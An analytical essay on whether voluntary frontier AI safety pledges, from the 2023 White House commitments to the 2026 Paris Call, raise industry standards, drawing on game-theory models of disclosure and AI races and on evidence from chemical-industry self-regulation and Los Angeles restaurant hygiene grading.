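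The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the pledge's four layers of "controls and audits". In the first, a company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment. Alignment here roughly means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

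The third layer brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator. This is a firmer promise of outside scrutiny than the Seoul one, which has companies consider external evaluations "as appropriate". But the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether the model is safe. If a company intended its controls to catch only the most serious misuse, an auditor could truthfully report that they worked as intended even if they missed other misuse.

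It also matters who counts as independent. Eleven days before the accord was signed, more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argued that AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. They also argued that evaluators should have full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. The quoted wording of the accord contains none of these conditions. It has each company "partner with" an auditor, which presumably means the company chooses its own.

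The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors. Neither the Free Press Journal's quotations nor Duball's summary includes a duty to publish anything or a deadline for putting the controls in place.

Duball reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as "a start". The agreement might well make companies safer by alerting directors to problems that engineers already know about. It does much less to make companies compete to be safer, because a company can't set out to beat an audit result that only its rival's board has seen.

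### The Paris Call of November 2026

In the Paris Call, as published by Government.nl, policy makers, researchers and developers "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also promise a shared public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, risk assessments and stress test results.

The standard format is the most useful new idea here. If two companies report their cyberattack tests in the same way, customers and rivals can see which did better. None of the earlier pledges commits developers to a common format for test results. But the signatories have not yet agreed on what the format will contain or set a date for it. The text also does not define "non-sensitive" and seems to leave each company to decide which findings qualify.

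In a separate clause, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and "known risks". They will also support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that does not now let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing them is consistent with its existing practice.

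The wording on internal testing is weaker still. Developers "recognize the importance" of rigorous red-teaming without quite promising to do it. They commit more firmly to building in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledge that people may remove safeguards from open-weight models but do not commit to a particular test before release.

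The copy of the declaration published by the Élysée, the French presidency, as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas where signatories want immediate results, as does the Dutch copy. The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website omits the word. This matters little in practice, because no version assigns anyone to check the findings that companies publish. Stanciuc reported that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power.

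Companies have kept signing new pledges since then. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles", which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

### The six pledges compared

| Pledge | Testing duty | Duty to publish results | Timing | Outside check | Sanction |
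|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases | Yes, except dangerous-capability findings that would be irresponsible to disclose | A report for each significant release, with no deadline | External red-teamers and prizes for finding faults; no monitoring | None |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Internal and independent external tests, especially before release | Recommended, including red-team results | A report for each significant release, with no deadline | Independent testers; the OECD publishes companies' own answers | None |
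| Seoul Commitments, 2024 | Risk assessment before release, using the company's own thresholds; red-teaming for severe threats | No explicit duty; companies publish a safety framework and general information on capabilities and limits | Framework by February 2025 | External evaluations "as appropriate" | None |
| Chinese Commitment, 2024 | Red-teaming before a release or update | No; companies disclose functions, limits and potential risks | No deadline for disclosure | General promise to accept oversight; no right of access | None |
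| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | None reported; findings go to a board committee | None reported | Independent auditor or evaluator of the company's controls | None announced |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Developers recognise the importance of internal red-teaming | Yes, for "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | No deadline | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None |

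### What one company would have to tell the public

The company discussed earlier released a model after retraining had cut its red team's success rate in cyberattack tests from 30% to 12%. Suppose it has accepted all six pledges and its model is the most powerful yet released, so that every definition covers the model.

The **White House commitments of 2023** require a public report with the results of the red-teaming that the company used to judge whether the model was ready. On a natural reading, this includes the 12% success rate. It is less clear whether the company must also publish the earlier 30%, since it never released that version. The company could object that cyberattacks are a dangerous capability and that disclosure would be irresponsible. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts that worked but a poor one to withhold the percentage, which would be of little use to an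 attacker. Still, no one could overrule the company if it wrote only that it had "identified and reduced cyber risks".

Under the **Hiroshima code**, the company should publish details of the evaluation and the red-team results, again including the 12% figure. If it only fills in the OECD form, it can describe how its red team works without giving any figures.

Under the **Seoul Commitments**, the company would have to compare the remaining danger with its own threshold. Its framework might, for example, rule out releasing any model that lets a beginner shut down a hospital's computers. If the retrained model can still do that, the company must not release it. If the model can only help a beginner write a convincing phishing email, the company may release it and need not publish the 12%. By releasing the model, the company still implies that the danger is below the threshold, and outsiders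 can use the framework to test that claim. If researchers later got the model to shut down a test copy of a hospital network, they would have good evidence that the company had broken its promise or tested badly.

Under the **Chinese Commitment**, one general sentence about misuse would probably still be enough.

Under the Joint Commitment as reported, the board committee would receive reports on the controls that detected the problem, and the external auditor would check whether those controls had worked. Arguably they had, since the company found the danger before launch. The company would not have to disclose any of this to the public.

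The **Paris Call** requires firms to disclose known risks. The company knows its model still helps with some cyberattacks, so it would have to mention this in some form. The 12% result belongs in the standardised findings unless the company classes it as sensitive, which it could easily do because the result is about cyberattacks.

The company would have to reveal the most under the 2023 texts, but even those would leave it a way to avoid disclosure. None of the six clearly requires it to publish anything before the model goes on sale. A rival trying to beat 12% would need the company to publish the figure and explain how it ran the test. The 2023 texts come closest to requiring the company to publish the figure, and only the Paris Call promises a common format.

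All of this concerns what companies promised, and their conduct can differ from it in either direction.

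## Theory: when public promises raise standards and when they do not

A pledge can make developers compete to be safer only if several things happen in turn. Suppose developer A promises to red-team its models and publish the results. It keeps the promise and reports that its testers got help with a cyberattack in 12% of their attempts. Outsiders compare this with developer B's figure of 30%. Some act on the difference, perhaps by moving a contract to A or turning down a job at B. B then cuts its own rate to 9% and publishes the result, which gives A a reason to improve again.

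Any of these steps can fail. The promise may be so loose that A can keep it without doing anything new, as with the Chinese Commitment's promise of "realistic" baselines. A may run the tests and publish only the flattering results. B may have used harder attacks than A, in which case its 30% might be the better score. Customers may know that A's model is safer and still buy B's because it writes better code. And B may react to losing the contract by releasing its next model sooner, with less testing.

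### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how strong the incentives have to be. Developers A and B each choose between testing a new model thoroughly and rushing it out. The numbers are profits in arbitrary units.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by testing and 11 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 3 by testing and 6 by rushing. A therefore gets 3 more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 6 each, although they would each have got 8 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise doesn't help, because A can promise to test and then rush.

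Now suppose outsiders give a reward, R, to any developer they think is careful, which might be extra customers, easier hiring or a friendlier regulator. A careful developer always gets R. A developer that rushes will also claim to be careful, and gets R unless outsiders catch it. They catch it with probability p, so on average it gets (1 − p)R.

If B tests, A now gets 8 + R by testing and 11 + (1 − p)R by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 3 + R by testing and 6 + (1 − p)R by rushing. In both cases testing pays only if

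pR > 3.

Testing is worthwhile only if outsiders catch more than 60% of empty claims when R = 5, or more than 30% when R = 10. If R is below 3, testing isn't worthwhile even if they catch every empty claim.

Both p and R are probably low for many of the promises in AI pledges. Outsiders can rarely catch a company that neglects its penetration tests, for example. As for R, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that buyers struggle to judge the safety of a complex model, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells its language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may spend too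 little because it isn't paid for all the value its safety work creates. Most companies that sign AI pledges are in the developer's position.

Outsiders can also wrongly condemn a careful developer. If they do so with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f)R > 3. With R = 5 and f = 10%, they have to catch more than 70% of empty claims. Wrongful condemnation could easily happen in AI, since someone usually finds a way around even a careful developer's safeguards, and reporters may not distinguish that from negligence.

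A penalty lowers the detection rate needed to deter empty claims. If a developer caught making an empty claim also loses F, testing beats lying when p(R + F) > 3, so with R and F both at 5 the necessary detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) reached a compatible conclusion with a different kind of model, in which successful strategies spread. It found that voluntary commitments led to good outcomes across short-term AI races if peers or an institution punished those who broke them. None of the six pledges compared earlier comes with an announced punishment of this kind.

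But a penalty for lying can't replace the reward. Suppose R is only 2 and F is very large. When its rival tests, a developer gets at most 10 if it tests and 11 if it rushes and says nothing, so it will rush and say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell (2006), in *Greenwash*, found a similar effect in a model of companies' environmental reports, where a campaign group may audit a company and penalize it for reporting selectively. Under some conditions, the threat makes the company disclose less.

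Developers also face each other repeatedly. Suppose A and B each test until the other rushes, and from then on always rush. By rushing now, A gets 11 once and 6 in every later round, instead of 8 every time. A then does better by testing, even without any reward from outsiders, if the chance of another round is above 60%. This assumes that B finds out at once. If B needs one more round to notice, A gets 11 twice, and the chance of each further round has to exceed about 77%. Publishing test results could therefore help even if only the rival reads them, because the rival would notice rushing sooner.

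In this game, a developer either tests or doesn't, so the most the reward can do is get both developers to test. For A to go further than B, outsiders must reward a developer more for being visibly safer than its rival, and to do that they need figures that let them compare the two. A list of signatories isn't enough, because everyone on it gets the same credit.

### Why firms might publish bad results anyway

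The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies will publish their results without any pledge, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers' red teams succeed in 4%, 12%, 24%, 40% and 70% of attempts. If no developer publishes its rate, buyers assume the average, 30%, for each. The three developers below 30% therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that a silent developer must be one of the two worst and assume 55%, so the developer with 40% gains by publishing too. Buyers can then work out that the last developer's rate is 70%, even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

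If sellers always disclosed their quality voluntarily because buyers took silence as a bad sign, a pledge to disclose would be pointless. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, by Dranove and Jin, lists the assumptions behind that prediction, and most of them do not hold for AI developers. Quality must lie along a single scale, sellers must know their own quality, disclosure must be free, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence. Competing sellers must also not react strategically to each other, which is implausible for frontier AI developers.

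The most damaging failure is that outsiders often can't check the claims. If the developer with a 70% rate can also announce 4%, buyers have no reason to believe anyone's 4%, and an honest developer gains nothing by publishing. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that repeatable third-party tests turn safety spending from a cost of doubtful value into an investment whose value a company can demonstrate. In the two-developer game, such tests raise p, and they may also raise R, because buyers will pay more for claims they believe.

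Disclosure also has drawbacks, which might include staff time, embarrassment, and hints to competitors about how a developer's model works. Suppose these outweigh any gain in reputation of less than 20 percentage points. The best three developers still publish, one after another, as buyers' opinion of silent companies gets worse. The developer at 40% would gain only 15 points over the 55% that buyers now assume, so it stays silent, as does the worst developer.

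The argument also depends on how the audience interprets silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory, where one player held private information and could reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Most buyers of AI models get no such feedback. For example, a hospital that picks a model whose developer published no test results may never learn how the model would have scored.

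Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, examined eight major transparency policies and concluded that disclosure works only when both the people who use the information and the organisations that supply it make it part of their everyday decisions. For AI, this might mean hospitals recording a model's red-team results on their purchasing forms. A system card that a few researchers read on the day of release would not be enough.

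A company may also not know what its audience wants, a situation discussed in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A high refusal rate might reassure a school but put off a cybersecurity firm that needs a model to write attack code. A developer hoping to sell to both could reasonably decide not to publish the rate.

Dranove and Jin also review reasons why even companies with good results may stay silent. A company that scores well today may fear that people will expect it to publish its next score, which might be worse. Disclosure can also reduce demand for a whole industry's products, which is why makers of relatively mild cigarettes didn't advertise how much less harmful their products were. A developer whose models help with biological weapons less often than any competitor's may likewise prefer that customers not think about biological weapons at all.

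Forcing companies to publish everything creates a different problem, because they can avoid bad results by not looking for them. A drug company that must disclose every study of side effects has a reason to run fewer studies. Pledges that require companies to publish results therefore also need to require testing, in enough detail that a company can't comply by running an easy test.

### Joining a club to borrow its name

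A company can test its models and publish the results without signing a commitment, but signing may improve its reputation. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compare a voluntary programme to a club whose members meet its standards and in return share a good reputation that non-members can't use. In their view, a programme has added something only if this shared reputation gets companies to do more than they would have done for their own private reasons.

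Their example is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. They cite estimates that a single facility spends between $25,000 and more than $100,000 to set up the required system and have outsiders audit it. The expense is part of the certificate's value, because a factory with no interest in the environment would be unlikely to pay it. They also suspect that the audits discourage members from deliberately breaking the rules.

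Signing an AI pledge requires almost nothing of a company by comparison. The weakest companies may therefore gain the most from signing, since a little-known developer with no safety team can appear on the same list as Anthropic or Alibaba. If that developer later causes a scandal, every signatory's reputation suffers a little.

A reputation shared by many companies gives each one only a weak incentive to test. Suppose outsiders can't tell the Chinese Commitment's 22 signatories apart, so each gets R multiplied by the share of signatories that really test. A company that stops testing lowers that share by one twenty-second. With R = 5, it loses about 0.23, far less than it gains if rushing is still worth 3. R would have to exceed 66 for testing to be the better choice. If outsiders can judge each company separately and catch enough empty claims, the much smaller R of the two-developer game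 is sufficient.

Clubs can deal with this by setting demanding entry requirements, auditing members, or expelling them. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in all such programmes between attracting members and upholding standards, and a strict club may end up with very few members. Potoski and Prakash note the opposite danger, that membership no longer distinguishes anyone once everyone has joined. A growing list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a pledge is working, and could be a sign that it requires very little.

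It may also matter who runs the club. In *Green Clubs*, Van 't Veld and Kotchen compared programmes run by governments, industries and environmental groups. They found that a government may prefer to leave a programme to industry if monitoring is perfect, the government can't control how many firms join, and the benefits to the public are small enough. These conditions hardly describe frontier AI, where monitoring is far from perfect and the benefits of avoiding a serious accident would extend far beyond the industry.

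### Can knowing more about a rival make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that more information can be harmful, in contrast to the arguments above. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

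When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how careful it can be before the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risk. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

The effect of information is large. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

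- 0% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if every team knows every other team's.

At low enmity, however, public information can be safer than private information. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that taking risks matters more than skill, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when teams know only their own. It is still lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own.

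In the theoretical model, information about capability makes the race more dangerous, and no developer publishes safety results. A pledge that leads developers to describe what their AI models can do, but not how well their safeguards held up, could therefore make a race worse while omitting the information that might help. The danger is probably modest for models already on sale, since rivals can buy access and measure them, but it is greater for models still in development.

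*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines how a warning about safety can also reveal capability. It considers a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous ability in its own model. A public warning lets defenders fix the problem, for example by patching software. But a competitor may infer from the warning that the laboratory has made progress, and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often than others.

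Rewards for warning have a mixed effect in Ding's model. Over a wide range, doubling the total benefit of reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so rivals speed up four times as often. If the laboratory benefits from warning only because defenders reduce a danger it shares, voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk of an accident. A large enough outside reward can remove that guarantee, because the laboratory may then issue warnings that do more to speed up the race than to prevent harm. In the simple game, by contrast, a bigger R was always better. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce how often a public warning provokes the rival. That would favour pledges to share some findings with defenders before, or instead of, the public.

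Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible.

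In that middle range, secrecy can make restraint break down. Suppose safety research advances at 40% of the maximum speed of AI development, and each firm sees the other's progress a year late. A firm that secretly races for that year gains a lead worth about seven months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Secret racing becomes more tempting as the delay grows, and beyond a certain delay restraint is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. But transparency only makes restraint possible, because with any delay, both firms racing is also a stable outcome.

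### When trust is enough

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, argue more broadly for cooperation. They identify five things that make a company more likely to invest in safety when its rivals might not: more trust that rivals will invest too, a bigger gain if everyone does, a smaller loss if rivals don't, a smaller gain from taking advantage of careful rivals, and a bigger loss if everyone rushes.

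In the original two-developer game, trust alone is not enough to make A test, because A gets more by rushing even if it is certain that B will test. If being first is worth less, so that rushing while the rival tests yields 7 instead of 11, A does best by doing whatever B does. When A is unsure what B will do, it does better by testing if it is more than 75% sure that B will test. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Here, even a promise with no penalty for breaking it could lead A to test, for example by raising its confidence in B from 60% to 80%. B would gain nothing by breaking its promise as long as it expects A to keep its own.

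So it matters which game developers are playing. Liability, shared danger and cautious customers all reduce the value of rushing, and being first may be worth less than people assume. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that later entrants often did better in other markets. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a race to the bottom arises when the advantage of going first leads firms to deploy too early. Under other conditions, they find that firms wait to learn from a rival's experience with the new technology.

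The number of firms also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) identify a critical number above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Letting firms bind themselves can help in some of the situations the paper studies, but a pledge that omits several leading developers leaves those developers free to race.

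The disagreement over openness comes mainly from different assumptions about whether developers can keep responding to each other's behavior. Armstrong and colleagues model a single race, so a team that learns its rival is close has no later round in which to reward restraint or punish recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond for as long as the race lasts, and Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly. Ongoing interaction seems closer to AI today, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. If companies believe the next model could decide the winner, openness about capabilities might do more harm than good. Armstrong and colleagues would still not always recommend secrecy, since they acknowledge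 that it makes trust and agreements harder to build.

### What the record should show

These theories suggest that a pledge might raise standards, or that it might be cheap talk, meaning a promise companies can make or break without consequence. They also suggest that companies might sign mainly to ward off regulation, which Askell and colleagues mention as a known use of self-regulation.

Suppose a law would cost each developer 8, and a well-publicised pledge cuts the chance of that law from 50% to 25%. The pledge then saves each developer 2 on average. That is a good reason to sign, but if legislators look only at signatures, it is no reason to do testing that costs 3. Developers that don't sign save just as much.

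| What to look at | If the pledge raises standards | If it is cheap talk | If it wards off regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories and similar non-signatories | Signatories improve more after signing | Both follow the same path | Both may improve while a law looks likely |
| What companies publish | Unflattering results as well as good ones, with methods | Good results and general statements | Material that answers legislators' current worries |
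| Rivals' response | They publish comparable or better results some months later | They respond to new products and ignore safety results | Companies act together around hearings and votes |
| Promises outsiders can't check | Companies keep these less well than the ones outsiders can check | Companies do only what already paid | Companies neglect these in favour of visible gestures |
| A company breaks its promise | It loses customers, staff or its place in the pledge | Nothing happens | Other signatories object if the scandal makes a law more likely |
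| The threat of a law fades | Companies keep up their efforts | Nothing changes | Efforts shrink |

An unflattering result that a company published when no law or leak forced it to is more useful evidence than a good result or a general statement, because it is much harder to explain as cheap talk. Evidence that companies respond to each other's safety figures is also useful, because only the theory of rising standards predicts that they will.

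The explanations can also overlap. Companies might sign to avoid a law and then improve because legislators check what they do. A law can also arrive even though companies tried to prevent it. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* describes how hedge funds became more open and still got new rules in both the United States and Europe. The best time to tell reputation from fear of regulation is therefore after a threatened law has gone away, when companies that were testing to satisfy customers should continue, while those doing it for legislators can stop.

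## What happened when other industries regulated themselves

AI pledges are only a few years old, but other industries have much longer records of voluntary safety programmes. In some of these industries, many firms never joined, so researchers can compare them with the members. Government agencies also collected figures on pollution, accidents or illness from both groups. Researchers studying AI pledges so far have few such comparison groups and little such government data.

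The chemical industry is the best-studied case, and it had a similar motive. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only on industries that the public thinks lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole US chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except those living within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could therefore do little by itself to win back trust.

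In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what companies should do without specifying the results they should achieve. One asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. The Chinese Commitment's "realistic" baselines give companies similar freedom.

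Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could revoke a company's membership for persistently ignoring the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other. This could also be a problem for AI companies.

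### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports from factories on their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary programme. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its reported emissions were above or below the prediction.

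Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted heavily compared with others in their branch of the industry were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a score whose annual change had a standard deviation of about 0.4. This difference was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

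After 1990, emissions from companies outside Responsible Care fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' emissions fell only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to non-members, which would be a form of upward competition. But other changes around 1990 could have had the same effect. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox later attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

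The larger problem is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the most stubborn pollution joined to improve their image, members would look bad even if the programme helped them cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that affect whether a firm joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join but would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Another factor was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

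Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a statistically equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the industry was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of normal progress. The exact figure deserves some caution because their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no significant effect in its main estimates. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

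King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, which could explain how a promise to pollute less can lead to more pollution. A member that has an accident or faces a lawsuit can say it was following accepted practice, so it has less reason to spend money on doing better. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after Responsible Care began. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner.

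#### Accidents were a different matter

Members did better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that joining prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Their estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants when they matched members with similar non-members, but they still valued the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

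Explosions destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while other people bear much of the harm from pollution. That may explain why the programme did better on accidents than on pollution, even though it lacked penalties for both. AI pledges could follow a similar pattern. A developer has good reasons to stop thieves from copying its model weights, but fewer reasons to spend months checking whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

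### What outside certification changed

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes two tests of the programme by a campaign group. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about one plant in ten answered all nine. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, which did not check whether companies were breaking regulations. When the group tried again in 1998, it found only a quarter of plants willing and able to share the required information.

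From 2005, members had to hire independent auditors to certify their management practices, and to renew the certificate every three years. Critics had asked for something close to this. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

The evidence since then is disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification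 may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, but it clearly didn't have a large one.

One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, not emissions. A company with a well-documented plan for cutting waste could presumably pass even if its waste increased that year. By 2002, regulation also covered much of the programme, so certification had less to add.

Audits seem to have worked better for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Li and colleagues cite studies by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, which compared certified facilities with uncertified ones and found that certification improved environmental performance. ISO auditors check management systems, as Responsible Care auditors do, so what auditors check can't fully explain the difference in results. A factory that chooses ISO certification stands out from its neighbours, whereas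 Responsible Care required every member to be certified. Factories that volunteer for an audit may also already be more committed to improving.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County was mandatory, unlike self-regulation. In November 1997, a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Health inspectors had visited these restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

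Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

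Some cities within the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, inspectors issued cards there, but restaurants could choose whether to display them. Hygiene improved almost as much in these cities, as one would expect if customers treat a missing card as a bad sign. But owners may have been preparing for the rule to reach them, so this is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works as well as compulsory disclosure.

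#### The dispute over illness

The 20% figure, one of the most cited results in research on disclosure, has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak in the years before the cards. Illness was already falling from its 1994 peak when grading began. When they applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading rules, they found almost the same apparent effect.

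In a reply with the same main title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the decline in Los Angeles was large compared with northern and central California but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, doubt that grading caused the drop in illness. The drop appeared across Southern California, an area of more than 55,000 square miles, within the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have graded all of the county's 20,000 or more restaurants. The more convincing explanation is that the outbreak seems to have come mainly from one large egg ranch, whose eggs were later pasteurised.

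Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to show that kitchens had become cleaner and inspectors hadn't just become more generous. Without those figures, it is harder to tell why scores rose. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that differences between inspectors made New York's grades unreliable, so generous or inconsistent marking is a real possibility.

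### Which lessons carry over to AI

**Outside checks** probably matter for AI too, but their value depends on what the outsiders check. A hygiene inspector looks at the kitchen, while a Responsible Care auditor looks at the company's system for managing its plants. The auditors in the White House accord of September 2026 would also check a company's controls, not its models. Timing is harder in AI than in either industry. Los Angeles inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year, and chemical companies renewed their certificates every three years. A frontier developer can release several models between two hygiene inspections, so auditors would have to test each major release to keep up.

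King and Lenox also argue that outsiders need to be "informed" to hold companies to account. In their own study, they could measure chemical companies' performance only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions. Researchers have no equally complete record of AI developers' test results.

**Expulsion** has less evidence behind it. Responsible Care's threat to expel members was empty, and none of the studies covered here compares a programme that expelled members with one that did not. The nearest example is the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which twice gave the federal regulator its own assessments. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, partly because the regulator stood behind it. But regulation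 had also reduced competition between nuclear operators, whereas AI developers compete fiercely.

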